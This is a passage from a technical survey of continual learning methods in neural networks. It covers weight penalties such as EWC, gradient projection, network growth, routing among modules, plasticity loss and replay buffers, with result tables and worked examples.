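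*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured how well the diagonal matches the full matrix, on a scale where 1 means identical up to a scale factor. The score was about 0.09, compared with 0.71 in the two-weight example. The paper also introduces a method that stores only diagonal information but forgets as little as a penalty with the full matrix, because the network's own dynamics supply the missing interactions. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a different approach for image generators, whose Fisher matrix is close to a single vector multiplied by itself. The matrix in the two-weight example has exactly this form, with the vector (1, 1), so two numbers would be enough to store all of it.

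### Errors in the importance estimates

Many implementations of EWC use the correct label of each old example instead of drawing one from the network's predictions. This "empirical Fisher" takes less computation, but it can fail badly. In the two-weight example, the error on A is zero after training, so every slope is zero and EWC protects neither weight.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that classifiers have a milder form of this problem. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε, the example's contribution to the penalty is roughly proportional to ε². Other things being equal, an example classified with 99% confidence contributes about a hundredth as much as one classified with 90% confidence, although later training can make the network forget both. Wiest's correction divides out this factor,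 and it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image recognition test, by 2.00 percentage points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the diagonal. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks in the task-incremental setting, accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 83.4% with a shortcut common in popular software and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The exact calculation on only 500 old examples per task gave 84.6% and took no longer than the shortcut. The best λ could differ by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another study may be useless. Many published EWC scores are therefore probably too low, though not by enough to change its standing.

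### Synaptic intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure importance during training instead of afterwards. At each step, they multiply the slope of the loss with respect to a weight by the change in that weight. The sum of these products over training, with the sign reversed, is the weight's share of the total fall in the loss, ω_k. If the weight has moved a distance Δ_k by the end of the task, its importance is

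Ω_k = ω_k / (Δ_k² + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method adds up these values over all past tasks and uses them as the stiffness of the springs.

This avoids vanishing slopes. If the two-weight network starts at (0, 0) and learns A, its loss falls from 2 to 0 and each weight gets credit for half of the fall, so both importances are close to 1. But the method still keeps only one number per weight, so it reaches the same kind of compromise as EWC.

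On ten permuted MNIST tasks, synaptic intelligence performed about as well as EWC. Zenke and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. On each of the five later tasks, the network did as well as or better than a new one trained on that task alone, so earlier learning helped.

### Learning without forgetting

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) protect the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before training on a new task, they run the new images through the old network and record its answers to the old task. A network that knows objects might label a picture of a kitchen as 90% "stove" and 10% "fridge". They then add output units for the new task and train with two losses together. One penalizes wrong answers on the new task, and the other, a distillation loss, penalizes departures from the recorded answers.

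The distillation loss uses softened probabilities. With the usual setting, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. This gives more weight to the less likely answers, which carry information about how similar the classes are.

The method's weakness is that the new images may represent the old task poorly. Li and Hoiem trained networks on large datasets and then on smaller ones, and the networks kept most of their old performance. They report that another group tested a nearly identical method going from small datasets to large ones and concluded that old data were necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks.

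### Gradient projection

A network can also learn without a penalty if each training step avoids the directions that old tasks use. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, multiply each layer's weight change by the matrix

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

The columns of A are the layer's old inputs, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant. P removes the part of the step that would alter the layer's response to those inputs. The system can update P after each batch, so it never has to store A.

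In the two-weight example, the only old input is (1, 1). With α at zero, P turns a step along (−1, 0) into one along (−½, ½), which leads straight to (0, 2). The inputs of A and B together span both dimensions, so after both tasks P is zero and the network cannot learn a third. Larger networks run out of space more slowly, but *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that projection leaves ever less space for new tasks and can break down when the tasks' inputs overlap heavily. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) saves space by protecting only the most important directions. Other methods use stored examples to compute their constraints on the gradient.

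Zeng and colleagues used projection to train a classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one class at a time. It reached 75.2% accuracy, against 78.3% for joint training and 4.3% for plain sequential training. The task was much easier because the classifier was a single layer on top of a frozen network already trained to extract image features. A test on handwritten Chinese characters is stronger evidence, because the features were learned from only 500 characters and the classifier then learned the other 3,255 in sequence with nearly 80% accuracy. These results show that projection can work in the class-incremental setting when the network already has good features.

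### A comparison across three settings

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, tested these families of methods under equal conditions, though the only gradient projection method they included needs stored examples. They used Split MNIST and a ten-task version of CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task. The networks had the same basic design throughout, with separate output layers only in the task-incremental setting. For CIFAR-100, the early layers came from training on CIFAR-10 and stayed frozen. Stored replay kept 100 images per class, and generative replay trained a second network to produce imitations of old images. The scores are final accuracies in percent, averaged over 20 runs for Split MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-100.

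| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
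| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Stored replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the network was told which task it faced, the weight penalties came close to joint training. But smaller separate networks with the same total number of weights did slightly better than either penalty, scoring 99.6% on digits and 76.8% on photographs. In the class-incremental setting, both penalties barely improved on sequential fine-tuning. Stored replay did far better on both datasets, while simple generative replay worked on digits but failed on photographs.

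### Why penalties fail when the classes must compete

In the task-incremental setting, training on each pair of digits teaches the distinctions that the test requires, and the penalty only has to preserve them. The class-incremental setting also requires the network to distinguish digits from different pairs. van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail in this setting because preserving what the network learned about each pair does not teach it these further distinctions. Replay does teach them, because it puts old and new digits into the same training batches.

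The quadratic approximation adds to the problem when all classes share an output layer. The Fisher value for the output bias of class k is the average of p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the probability the network gives that class. If a network trained on 0s and 1s gives "2" a probability of 0.1% for a picture of a 0, this value is about 0.001, so the penalty for changing the bias for "2" is very weak. If training on 2s and 3s then raises this bias by 8, the probability of "2" for the old picture rises to about 75%. The loss on that picture rises by about 1.4, but the quadratic approximation predicts a rise of only 0.03. A larger λ would strengthen the penalty on this bias, but also the penalties on all the other parameters.

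Neither explanation covers the domain-incremental setting, where every task uses the same two answers and EWC still gained only 3 points on Split MNIST. Part of the reason may be that EWC ignores interactions between weights.

### The case for doing without stored data

Defenders of these methods reply that replay has an unfair advantage because it keeps old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the stored data must grow with the number of tasks. Li and Hoiem point out that the old data may be proprietary, unwieldy or unrecorded. EWC needs only two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance, however many tasks there are, because the quadratic penalties for all the tasks can be added into one.

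The argument about storage is weak at the scale of these tests. The Split MNIST network has about 478,000 weights, and EWC stores two extra numbers for each, which take up nearly 4 megabytes at four bytes per number. The 1,000 images in the replay buffer take up 0.8 megabytes. A buffer would need more storage than EWC only with many more classes or larger images. The argument about access is stronger, since a developer who is not allowed to keep medical records, for instance, cannot replay them, however little space they take up.

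Keeping the network at a fixed size also limits new learning. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and again found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly poorer learning of new tasks. Over long sequences of tasks, new learning gets worse as the penalties accumulate. Using a simplified model, *NORACL* (2026) derives that the share of each new task's information that an EWC network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks if the network stays the same size.

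## Adding neurons, layers and modules for new tasks

Network growth avoids the limits of a fixed-size network by adding new weights. If a developer freezes the old weights and trains only the new ones, training on a new task cannot change what the old weights compute. Methods differ in what they add and how they decide when to add it. They may add single neurons, a whole network for each task, or small modules on top of a pretrained model.

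### Neurons that store prototypes

Stephen Grossberg proposed adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 as a theory of human cognition. It led to a family of networks that recruit a new neuron when an input is too unlike anything they have stored. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe the simplest of them, ART 1, which sorts patterns of on/off features into categories without using labels. Each category neuron stores a prototype, the set of features that members of the category share. For each input, the network goes through a cycle:

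1. The category neuron that responds most strongly to the input wins.
2. The network compares the winner's prototype with the input.
3. If the match is good enough, the prototype moves towards the features that the two have in common.
4. If the match is too poor, the network switches off the winner and tries the next best neuron.
5. If no stored prototype matches well enough, an unused neuron takes the input as the start of a new category.

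Vigilance is the minimum match the network accepts. In ART 1, the match is the share of the input's active features that the prototype also contains. Suppose an input has five active features and the winning prototype contains three of them, a match of 0.6. With vigilance at 0.5, the network accepts the match and trims the prototype to those three features. With vigilance at 0.8, it leaves the prototype unchanged and continues searching. Higher vigilance therefore produces narrower categories, such as one person's face rather than faces in general. ARTMAP, a version for labelled data, raises vigilance after a wrong prediction just enough to trigger a search for a better category.

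ART avoids forgetting by comparing each input with a prototype before learning, so an input that differs too much from the prototype never alters it. This works until the network has used up its neurons. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended the method to inputs with graded values. In both versions, the categories depend heavily on the order in which the data arrive.

The grow-when-required network, which Stephen Marsland, Jonathan Shapiro and Ulrich Nehmzow introduced in 2002, has no fixed stock of neurons. Each neuron has a position w in the space of possible inputs, and links join neurons that respond to similar inputs. Each neuron also has a habituation counter h, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the neuron gains experience. For each input x, the algorithm takes these steps:

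1. Find the closest neuron and the second closest, and link them.
2. Compute the activity of the closest neuron, a = exp(−‖x − w‖), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. If the activity and the counter are both below their thresholds, insert a new neuron halfway between w and x. Link it to the two neurons from step 1 and remove the link between them.
4. Otherwise, move the closest neuron by ε × h × (x − w), where ε is a learning rate, and move its linked neighbours by less.
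5. Lower the counters of these neurons, and delete links that have grown too old and neurons that have no links left.

The habituation check keeps the network from growing when an existing neuron only needs more training. In the following invented example, the closest neuron is at (1, 1), the learning rate is 0.1, and the thresholds are 0.5 for activity and 0.1 for the counter.

| Input | Activity | Counter h | What happens |
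|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.37 | 0.6 | The neuron moves to (1, 1.06) |
| (1, 2) | 0.37 | 0.05 | A new neuron appears at (1, 1.5) and the old one stays where it is |
| (1, 1.3) | 0.74 | 0.05 | The neuron moves to (1, 1.0015) |

A neuron that has already been updated many times therefore hardly moves, whatever the input. A link ages only when one of its neurons is the closest to an input, so the network also keeps neurons for inputs it no longer receives.

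Both kinds of network compare inputs directly with stored patterns. This suits inputs with meaningful features, but two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. A system that handles raw photographs also has to learn the features, so growth has to happen inside a deep network.

### Growing neurons inside a deep network

Draelos, Miner and colleagues (2016) took the idea for *Neurogenesis Deep Learning* from neurogenesis, the birth of new neurons, which continues in the adult hippocampus. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a series of layers (the encoder) and then rebuilds it (the decoder). They started with the digits 1 and 7, then introduced the other eight one at a time. At first, the network's reconstructions of unfamiliar digits looked like 1s or 7s. The reconstruction error, the difference between an image and its reconstruction,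 therefore shows when the network lacks the necessary features.

The algorithm works through the encoder layer by layer. If too many images of a new digit have a reconstruction error above a threshold, it adds neurons to the layer and trains them on those images. The weights into the new neurons learn at the full rate, the existing encoder weights stay frozen, and the decoder weights learn at a hundredth of the full rate. The algorithm then trains the whole layer at this low rate on the new images mixed with imitations of old ones, which the decoder generates from stored statistics about each class. It repeats both steps until few images have errors above the threshold or the layer reaches its maximum size.

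Draelos and colleagues compared this method with fixed networks that started at the growing network's final size. Without replayed imitations, neither the growing network nor the fixed one learned to reconstruct all ten digits well. Both improved greatly with them, so most of the protection against forgetting came from replay, but the growing network did slightly better and preserved the old digits better.

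In a second test, the network first learned all ten digits, then 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The growing network finished with lower errors than the fixed one on every class, and it needed fewer new neurons over time. The letter M required many, but by the time the network reached W, it already had most of the features it needed. Both tests measured only how well the network redrew the characters, not how well it could identify them.

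In *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017) developed a three-stage method for classification that keeps no old data. They wanted to prevent features from drifting from their original meaning, as when a network that has learned to detect a zebra's stripes then trains on striped T-shirts.

**Selective retraining.** The network starts out sparse because a penalty on the absolute size of its weights drives most of them to zero. For a new task, the algorithm first trains only a new output unit, which connects to just a few units in the last hidden layer. It then traces these connections back to the input to find the part of the network that the new task uses, and retrains only that part.

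**Expansion.** If the loss is still above a threshold, the algorithm adds k neurons to each layer and trains them with a further penalty, called group sparsity:

γ Σ ‖w_g‖

Here w_g is the vector of all the weights into one new neuron, ‖w_g‖ is its length, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the weights toward zero with the same strength however small they get, whereas the push from a penalty on the squared length would weaken as they shrink. If a neuron does too little to reduce the loss, all its incoming weights reach zero together and the algorithm deletes it.

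**Splitting.** The algorithm then measures how much each old neuron's incoming weights have changed. If they have changed too much, it duplicates the neuron so that the old and new tasks can have separate versions, and briefly trains the network again. Each neuron has a timestamp, so the network can perform an old task without using neurons added after that task.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on rotated and noisy digits, on CIFAR-100, and on a sequence of 50 tasks about animals. It did about as well as a separate network for each task, while using 18.0%, 60.3% and 11.9% of the weights respectively. EWC did worse on all three. Adding the same number of neurons to every layer also did worse, even when the resulting network was about the same size, so it mattered where the network grew. The timestamps only work if someone names the task, so these results are task-incremental. Separate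 networks don't forget in that setting either, so the method's advantage over them is that it uses fewer weights.

### A new column for each task

Progressive networks take a simpler approach and never change an old weight. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give each task its own network, called a column. When a task is finished, they freeze its column and start a new one with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it and, through lateral connections, from the corresponding layer of every earlier column:

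h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) h(k, i−1) + Σ U(k, j, i) h(j, i−1) ), for j = 1 to k − 1

Here h(k, i) is the output of layer i in column k, W contains the weights within the column, U contains the lateral weights from column j, and f sets negative values to zero. No connections lead from new columns to old ones, so an old column's outputs stay the same.

Rusu and colleagues tested progressive networks on altered versions of the video game Pong, a range of Atari games, and three-dimensional mazes. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Each method's score is the area under its learning curve on a new game, scaled so that a network trained from scratch on that game scores 100. The table gives the mean and median scores.

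| Method | Pong versions | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, only the output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Old network, all layers retrained | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Two columns, the first trained on another game | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
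| Four columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

Progressive networks learned new games about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or somewhat better, and they could still play the old ones. In the mazes, a few large successes account for their mean score of 491, and their median was hardly higher than for fine-tuning. The random frozen column shows that some of the gain on Pong came from the network's larger size. Each score is the average of the best three of 25 runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

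The first row shows that freezing can prevent new learning. We can see why in the two-weight network, which solved task A by adding its two inputs. Suppose a frozen hidden unit computes this sum, and a new task requires different answers for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The unit outputs 1 for both inputs, so no output weight can separate them. The network keeps its solution to task A but cannot learn the new task from this feature.

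A progressive column avoids this limit because it also receives the input directly. Yet in two of the twelve Atari games, the old columns made learning worse, an effect called negative transfer. In the worst cases, the new column relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may quickly lead training to a mediocre solution it cannot escape, or may allow play good enough that the system stops exploring.

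The lateral connections also make the network grow quickly. If each hidden layer in a column has 1,000 units, a single column needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million weights between one hidden layer and the next. Column k needs another million for each of the k − 1 columns before it, so K columns need K(K + 1)/2 million. For ten tasks this comes to 55 million, compared with 10 million for ten separate networks.

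*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, a paper from November 2026, reduces the number of weights by building each lateral connection from two thin matrices. For layers of d units, the number falls from d² to 2rd, where r is a small number called the rank. With a rank of 16, each connection in the example needs 32,000 weights instead of a million.

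| Tasks | Separate networks | Progressive network | Progressive network with rank-16 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 3 million | 2.03 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 55 million | 11.4 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 5,050 million | 258 million |

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) adds a gate to each earlier column, a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales the column's contribution. For a new robot skill, the network can then use the columns that help and suppress unrelated ones, which should reduce negative transfer.

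### New feature extractors and small modules

*DER* (Yan, Xie and He, 2021) introduced dynamically expandable representation for class-incremental learning. Each group of new classes gets its own feature extractor, a full image network without an output layer. The earlier extractors stay frozen, and there are no lateral connections between extractors. A single classifier receives the features from all the extractors side by side, so no one has to specify which extractor to use for an image. Yan and colleagues keep 2,000 old images to train the classifier. They also train the new extractor on an extra task, distinguishing the new classes from each other and from all the old classes grouped as one.

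After each step, they prune the new extractor. Every channel (a group of units that detect the same feature across the image) has a mask value between 0 and 1. A penalty on the share of weights in use pushes these values down, and at the end the algorithm removes the channels whose masks have reached zero.

The results below are for CIFAR-100 split into 10 or 50 steps. Accuracies and weight counts are averages over all steps, so the accuracies are higher than at the end of training. Weight aligning, the best earlier method in this test, uses one network and corrects the output layer's bias towards recent classes.

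| Method | Weights, 10 steps | Accuracy, 10 steps | Weights, 50 steps | Accuracy, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight aligning | 11.2 million | 69.5% | 11.2 million | 64.3% |
| Expandable representation, unpruned | 61.6 million | 75.4% | 285.6 million | 72.4% |
| Expandable representation, pruned | 5.0 million | 74.6% | 10.2 million | 72.1% |
| Joint training | 11.2 million | 80.4% | 11.2 million | 81.7% |

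Network growth raised accuracy well above what replay achieved alone. With the same stored images but no new extractors, average accuracy over ten steps was 61.8%. Adding new extractors raised it to 73.3%, and adding the extra task raised it to 75.4%.

Freezing the old extractors still did not prevent all losses. After the last of the ten steps, the unpruned network's accuracy had fallen to 65.3%. When Yan and colleagues retrained the classifier on all the data and tested each group of classes separately, accuracy on the old groups had risen slightly, so their features were intact. But the network could not reliably tell old classes from new ones, a distinction it had to learn from a few stored images.

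Recent methods more often add small modules to a large pretrained model whose own weights stay frozen. An adapter is a small network inserted between existing layers. A low-rank module instead adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 12,288, about 2% as many, so 48 modules would take up as much space as W. *MILE* (2026) trains one such module for each task of labelling the pixels in images, and estimates that tens of modules would fit in the space of one full model.

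Developers can also insert whole layers. LLaMA Pro, a language model from 2024, has eight new blocks of layers among the 32 original ones, increasing its size from about 7 billion to 8.3 billion weights. The last weights in each new block start at zero, so at first the block passes its input on unchanged. Training then updates only the new blocks. The model's old answers can still change, because each new block changes what the frozen blocks above it receive.

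A mixture of experts contains several alternative modules, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that sets the weight of each one. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes one of the largest designs of this kind. Each task adds an expert and a router. One additional expert is shared by all tasks and is always active.

### Containing the cost

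Any method that adds a part for every task needs more storage, and often more computation, as tasks accumulate. In the unpruned expandable representation, each extractor has 11.2 million weights, so the network has 112 million after 10 steps and 560 million after 50. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points out that this network must run every extractor for each prediction, even the irrelevant ones.

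On CIFAR-100, pruning removed more than 90% of the weights and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was less successful on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where it cut the average number of weights from 61.6 million to 14.5 million but lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 66.7%, only about one point above weight aligning. Pruning also happens after training, so a full-sized extractor must still be trained at every step. It may be possible to prune progressive networks too, since Rusu and colleagues found that each added column relied on a smaller share of the available features.

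Tasks can also share modules. *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026) introduces a gating method that adds a low-rank module only when the existing ones are not enough. On CIFAR-100 it used 5 to 8 modules, compared with 10 for SD-LoRA, a 2025 method that adds one module per task. On a 20-task version of ImageNet-R it used 6 or 7 instead of 20, which reduced the added weights by 65–70%. Accuracy was the same or better on both. This is strong evidence that one module per task is more than these tests require, though tasks drawn from a single collection of images probably have more in common than tasks in general.

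A developer can also merge low-rank modules by adding them to the original matrix. Merging removes the extra computing and the need to choose a module, but it lets the tasks interfere again. In the two-weight example, suppose the weights start at (0, 0), task A's module adds (1, 1), and task B's module then adds (−1, 0). The merged weights are (0, 1), the same weights that training on B alone after A would have produced. The output on A falls from 2 to 1.

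SD-LoRA learns a multiplier for each module, which could solve this problem. If both multipliers were 2, the merged weights would be (0, 2), which solve both tasks. But B's loss is zero whenever the two multipliers are equal, so training on B doesn't favor 2 over 1. Finding the multipliers that solve both tasks still requires some information about A.

### Choosing a module when no one names the task

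Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that a progressive network needs the task's name to know which column to use. In the class-incremental setting nobody supplies it. If the wrong module has no output for the correct class, then

P(correct answer) = P(correct module) × P(correct answer, given the correct module)

A system that picks the correct module 80% of the time and then answers correctly 95% of the time is right in 76% of cases. Freezing the modules keeps their own accuracy from falling, but the system tends to pick the correct module less often as modules are added, because there are more wrong ones to choose from. As with the weight penalties, the difficulty is telling apart classes that never appeared together in training.

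One approach gives each module an autoencoder and picks the module whose autoencoder best reconstructs the input. *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026) found that using only the single best match is fragile when tasks resemble each other. It therefore combines the answers of all the modules, with weights that depend on their reconstruction errors ε:

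Weight of module i = exp(−s ε_i) / Σ exp(−s ε_j), summed over all modules j

Here s sets how strongly the weights favour the module with the lowest error. With s at 50, errors of 0.10 and 0.12 give weights of 73% and 27%, while errors of 0.10 and 0.30 give the first module practically all the weight. If every error is too high, the system rejects the input as unfamiliar. However, a low reconstruction error shows only that an image looks familiar, and two tasks may use similar images for different purposes.

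A learned router can use more information, but it also trains on a sequence of tasks, so it can forget. *SAME* (2026) studied this in models that follow instructions about images. After such a model had learned to read text in pictures, its router could send object-location requests to irrelevant experts. The experts also changed, because several tasks shared them. To separate the two problems, the researchers froze the experts from each stage of training and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy on that task still declined from stage to stage, so correct routing alone could not restore it.

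The proposed remedies resemble those for fixed networks. *SAME* restricts the router's updates to directions that matter for the current task, much as gradient projection does. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) trains the router to keep sending old classes to the same experts as the number of experts grows.

The design for more than 300 tasks keeps a separate router for each task. Small classifiers pick the most suitable routers, and each of these picks a few experts. Only the chosen experts run, which limits the computation for each prediction. But storage grows faster than the number of tasks, because the router for task t needs a set of weights for each of the t experts that exist by then. With 768 features, a common size, the routers for 300 tasks would contain about 35 million weights in every layer that has such a module.

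### Replacing units instead of adding them

A network of fixed size may also lose the ability to learn new tasks, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, each of which involved telling two classes apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the accuracy of a network without hidden layers. This loss of plasticity appeared across many network designs and training methods.

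This can happen, for example, when units stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training pushes a unit's total input below zero for every example, its output and the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights are always zero. Gradient descent then never changes those weights, and the unit stays useless unless its inputs change.

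Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, resets a small fraction of little-used units throughout training. It measures a unit's usefulness by its contribution utility, a running average of

|output of the unit| × Σ |outgoing weight|

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 scores 0.15. One with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 scores only 0.06, because the next layer barely uses it. *CBPNet* (2025), which applies the method to small devices, sets out the replacement procedure:

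1. Each unit has an age counter, and only units above a minimum age are candidates for replacement.
2. Among these, the algorithm selects units with low utility, at a very low rate.
3. It gives each selected unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb the network at first.
4. It resets the unit's age to zero. Without this grace period, the new unit would be replaced at once, because its outgoing weights of zero give it a utility of zero.

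Dohare and colleagues report that this kept networks plastic indefinitely and conclude that gradient descent needs a random component for sustained learning. Their results leave some room for other remedies, since a penalty on large weights also considerably reduced the problem, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks without nonlinear functions do not lose plasticity. Such networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper looks for designs that are nonlinear but keep some of this behaviour.

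Continual backpropagation does not protect old knowledge and may even increase forgetting, because a unit's utility depends on what it contributes to the current data. In the network that learns birds and then fish, a unit that detects feathers would contribute little during the fish phase, so the algorithm might replace it. Freezing would save the feather detector, but it would also preserve any units that no task uses.

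Whether loss of plasticity matters in practice depends on how long and how varied the training is. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes an earlier test on language models for using only eight tasks, which may be too few for the problem to appear. In a test on simulated robots, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally did no better than the standard learning algorithm it was added to. According to the paper, a lack of stability limited these robots, so making them more plastic did not help.

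## Replaying stored examples

Freezing old modules protects what they have learned, but the network still needs examples of both old and new classes to learn to tell them apart. Replay, which psychologists called rehearsal, supplies the old examples. Ratcliff tried a simple form in 1990, training the network on each new item together with a few of the most recent ones, but it helped little. Robins returned to the idea in *Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (1993), and in 1995 he compared several schedules. The best was "sweep rehearsal", which trained the network on each new item alongside a few old ones, chosen afresh at random on every pass. Over many passes this covered everything the network had learned, whereas Ratcliff's schedule protected only the latest items.

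*Replay in Deep Learning* (2021) attributes forgetting to the loss of the shuffled batches that ordinary training relies on, and replay partly restores them. In the two-weight network, A has only one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, and storing it is enough to supply the missing gradient from A. Training on this example alongside B ends at the weights (0, 2), as mixed training did.

### The buffer and the training step

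Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe the standard method, experience replay, for data that arrive only once:

1. Take a small batch of new examples (10 in their experiments).
2. Draw equally many at random from the replay buffer, the store of past examples.
3. Take one gradient step on the two batches together.
4. Update the buffer with the new examples.

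*TypiCore* (2026) writes the combined loss as

L = λ L_buffer + (1 − λ) L_new

Two batches of equal size correspond to λ = ½. A higher λ favours stability, and a lower one favours plasticity.

The buffer should remain a fair sample of everything so far, although nobody knows in advance how long the stream will be. Reservoir sampling achieves this. The first M examples fill the M slots of the buffer. When the nth example arrives after that, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, the new example replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. At any moment, every example seen so far has the same probability of being in the buffer:

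M/n

If a buffer has 100 slots, the 1,000th example enters it with a probability of 100/1,000, or 10%. Before this step, each earlier example was in the buffer with a probability of 100/999. The new example replaces any given stored example with a probability of 1/1,000, since it has to both enter the buffer and be assigned that example's slot. Each earlier example therefore remains in the buffer with a probability of 100/999 × 999/1,000, which is also 10%.

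Giving every example an equal chance of being stored can still leave some classes out of the buffer. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, about 31 classes would have no stored example. A ring buffer avoids this by giving each class its own slots and overwriting the oldest example of that class.

### How much a tiny buffer helps

Chaudhry and colleagues tested both kinds of buffer on 17 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. The network trained on each new image once and received the task identity at test time. Sequential fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 40.6%, EWC 41.2% and joint training 68.3%.

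| Stored images per class | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring buffer | 56.2% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| Reservoir sampling | 53.1% | 59.7% | 65.5% | 68.5% |

Replaying one stored image per class, 85 out of 42,500, closed more than half of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. With so few images, the ring buffer did better than reservoir sampling, which lost whole classes, but reservoir sampling did better from five images per class. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a ring buffer once any class has only one image left. Replay raised training time from 87 to 116 seconds, a smaller increase than with EWC.

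A buffer this small helps much less when the network has to choose among all classes. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) split Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten tasks. With 200 stored images, plain replay reached 8.5% accuracy in the class-incremental setting, hardly better than the 7.9% of a network with no protection. With 5,120 images it reached 27.4%, far below the 60.0% of joint training.

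Surprisingly, even a handful of stored images helps, although the network trains on them repeatedly and would be expected to memorize them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, had dismissed training directly on the stored examples for this reason.

To see why it works anyway, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then on the same digits at a different angle. The buffer held ten images from the first task, one per digit. The network scored 85% on the first task after training on it. When they continued training on the ten images alone, the network overfit badly and the score fell to 40%. When they added the second task's data, the network still memorized the ten images, but it usually did better on other digits from the first task. The new data acted as a regularizer, keeping the network from fitting the ten images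 in a way that failed on others.

This protection depends on how the tasks are related. When the angles differed by less than 20 degrees, training on the second task alone improved accuracy on the first. When the second task turned the digits almost upside down, so that a 2 could look like a 5, training on the new data along with the buffer gave 30% accuracy on the first task, compared with 40% for the buffer alone. Replay was still better than training on the second task alone.

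### Chosen examples and class averages

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, designed a method for the class-incremental setting that chooses its stored images, called exemplars, with care. The buffer holds K images in total, so each of the t classes seen so far gets K/t of them. When a new group of classes arrives, the method goes through these steps:

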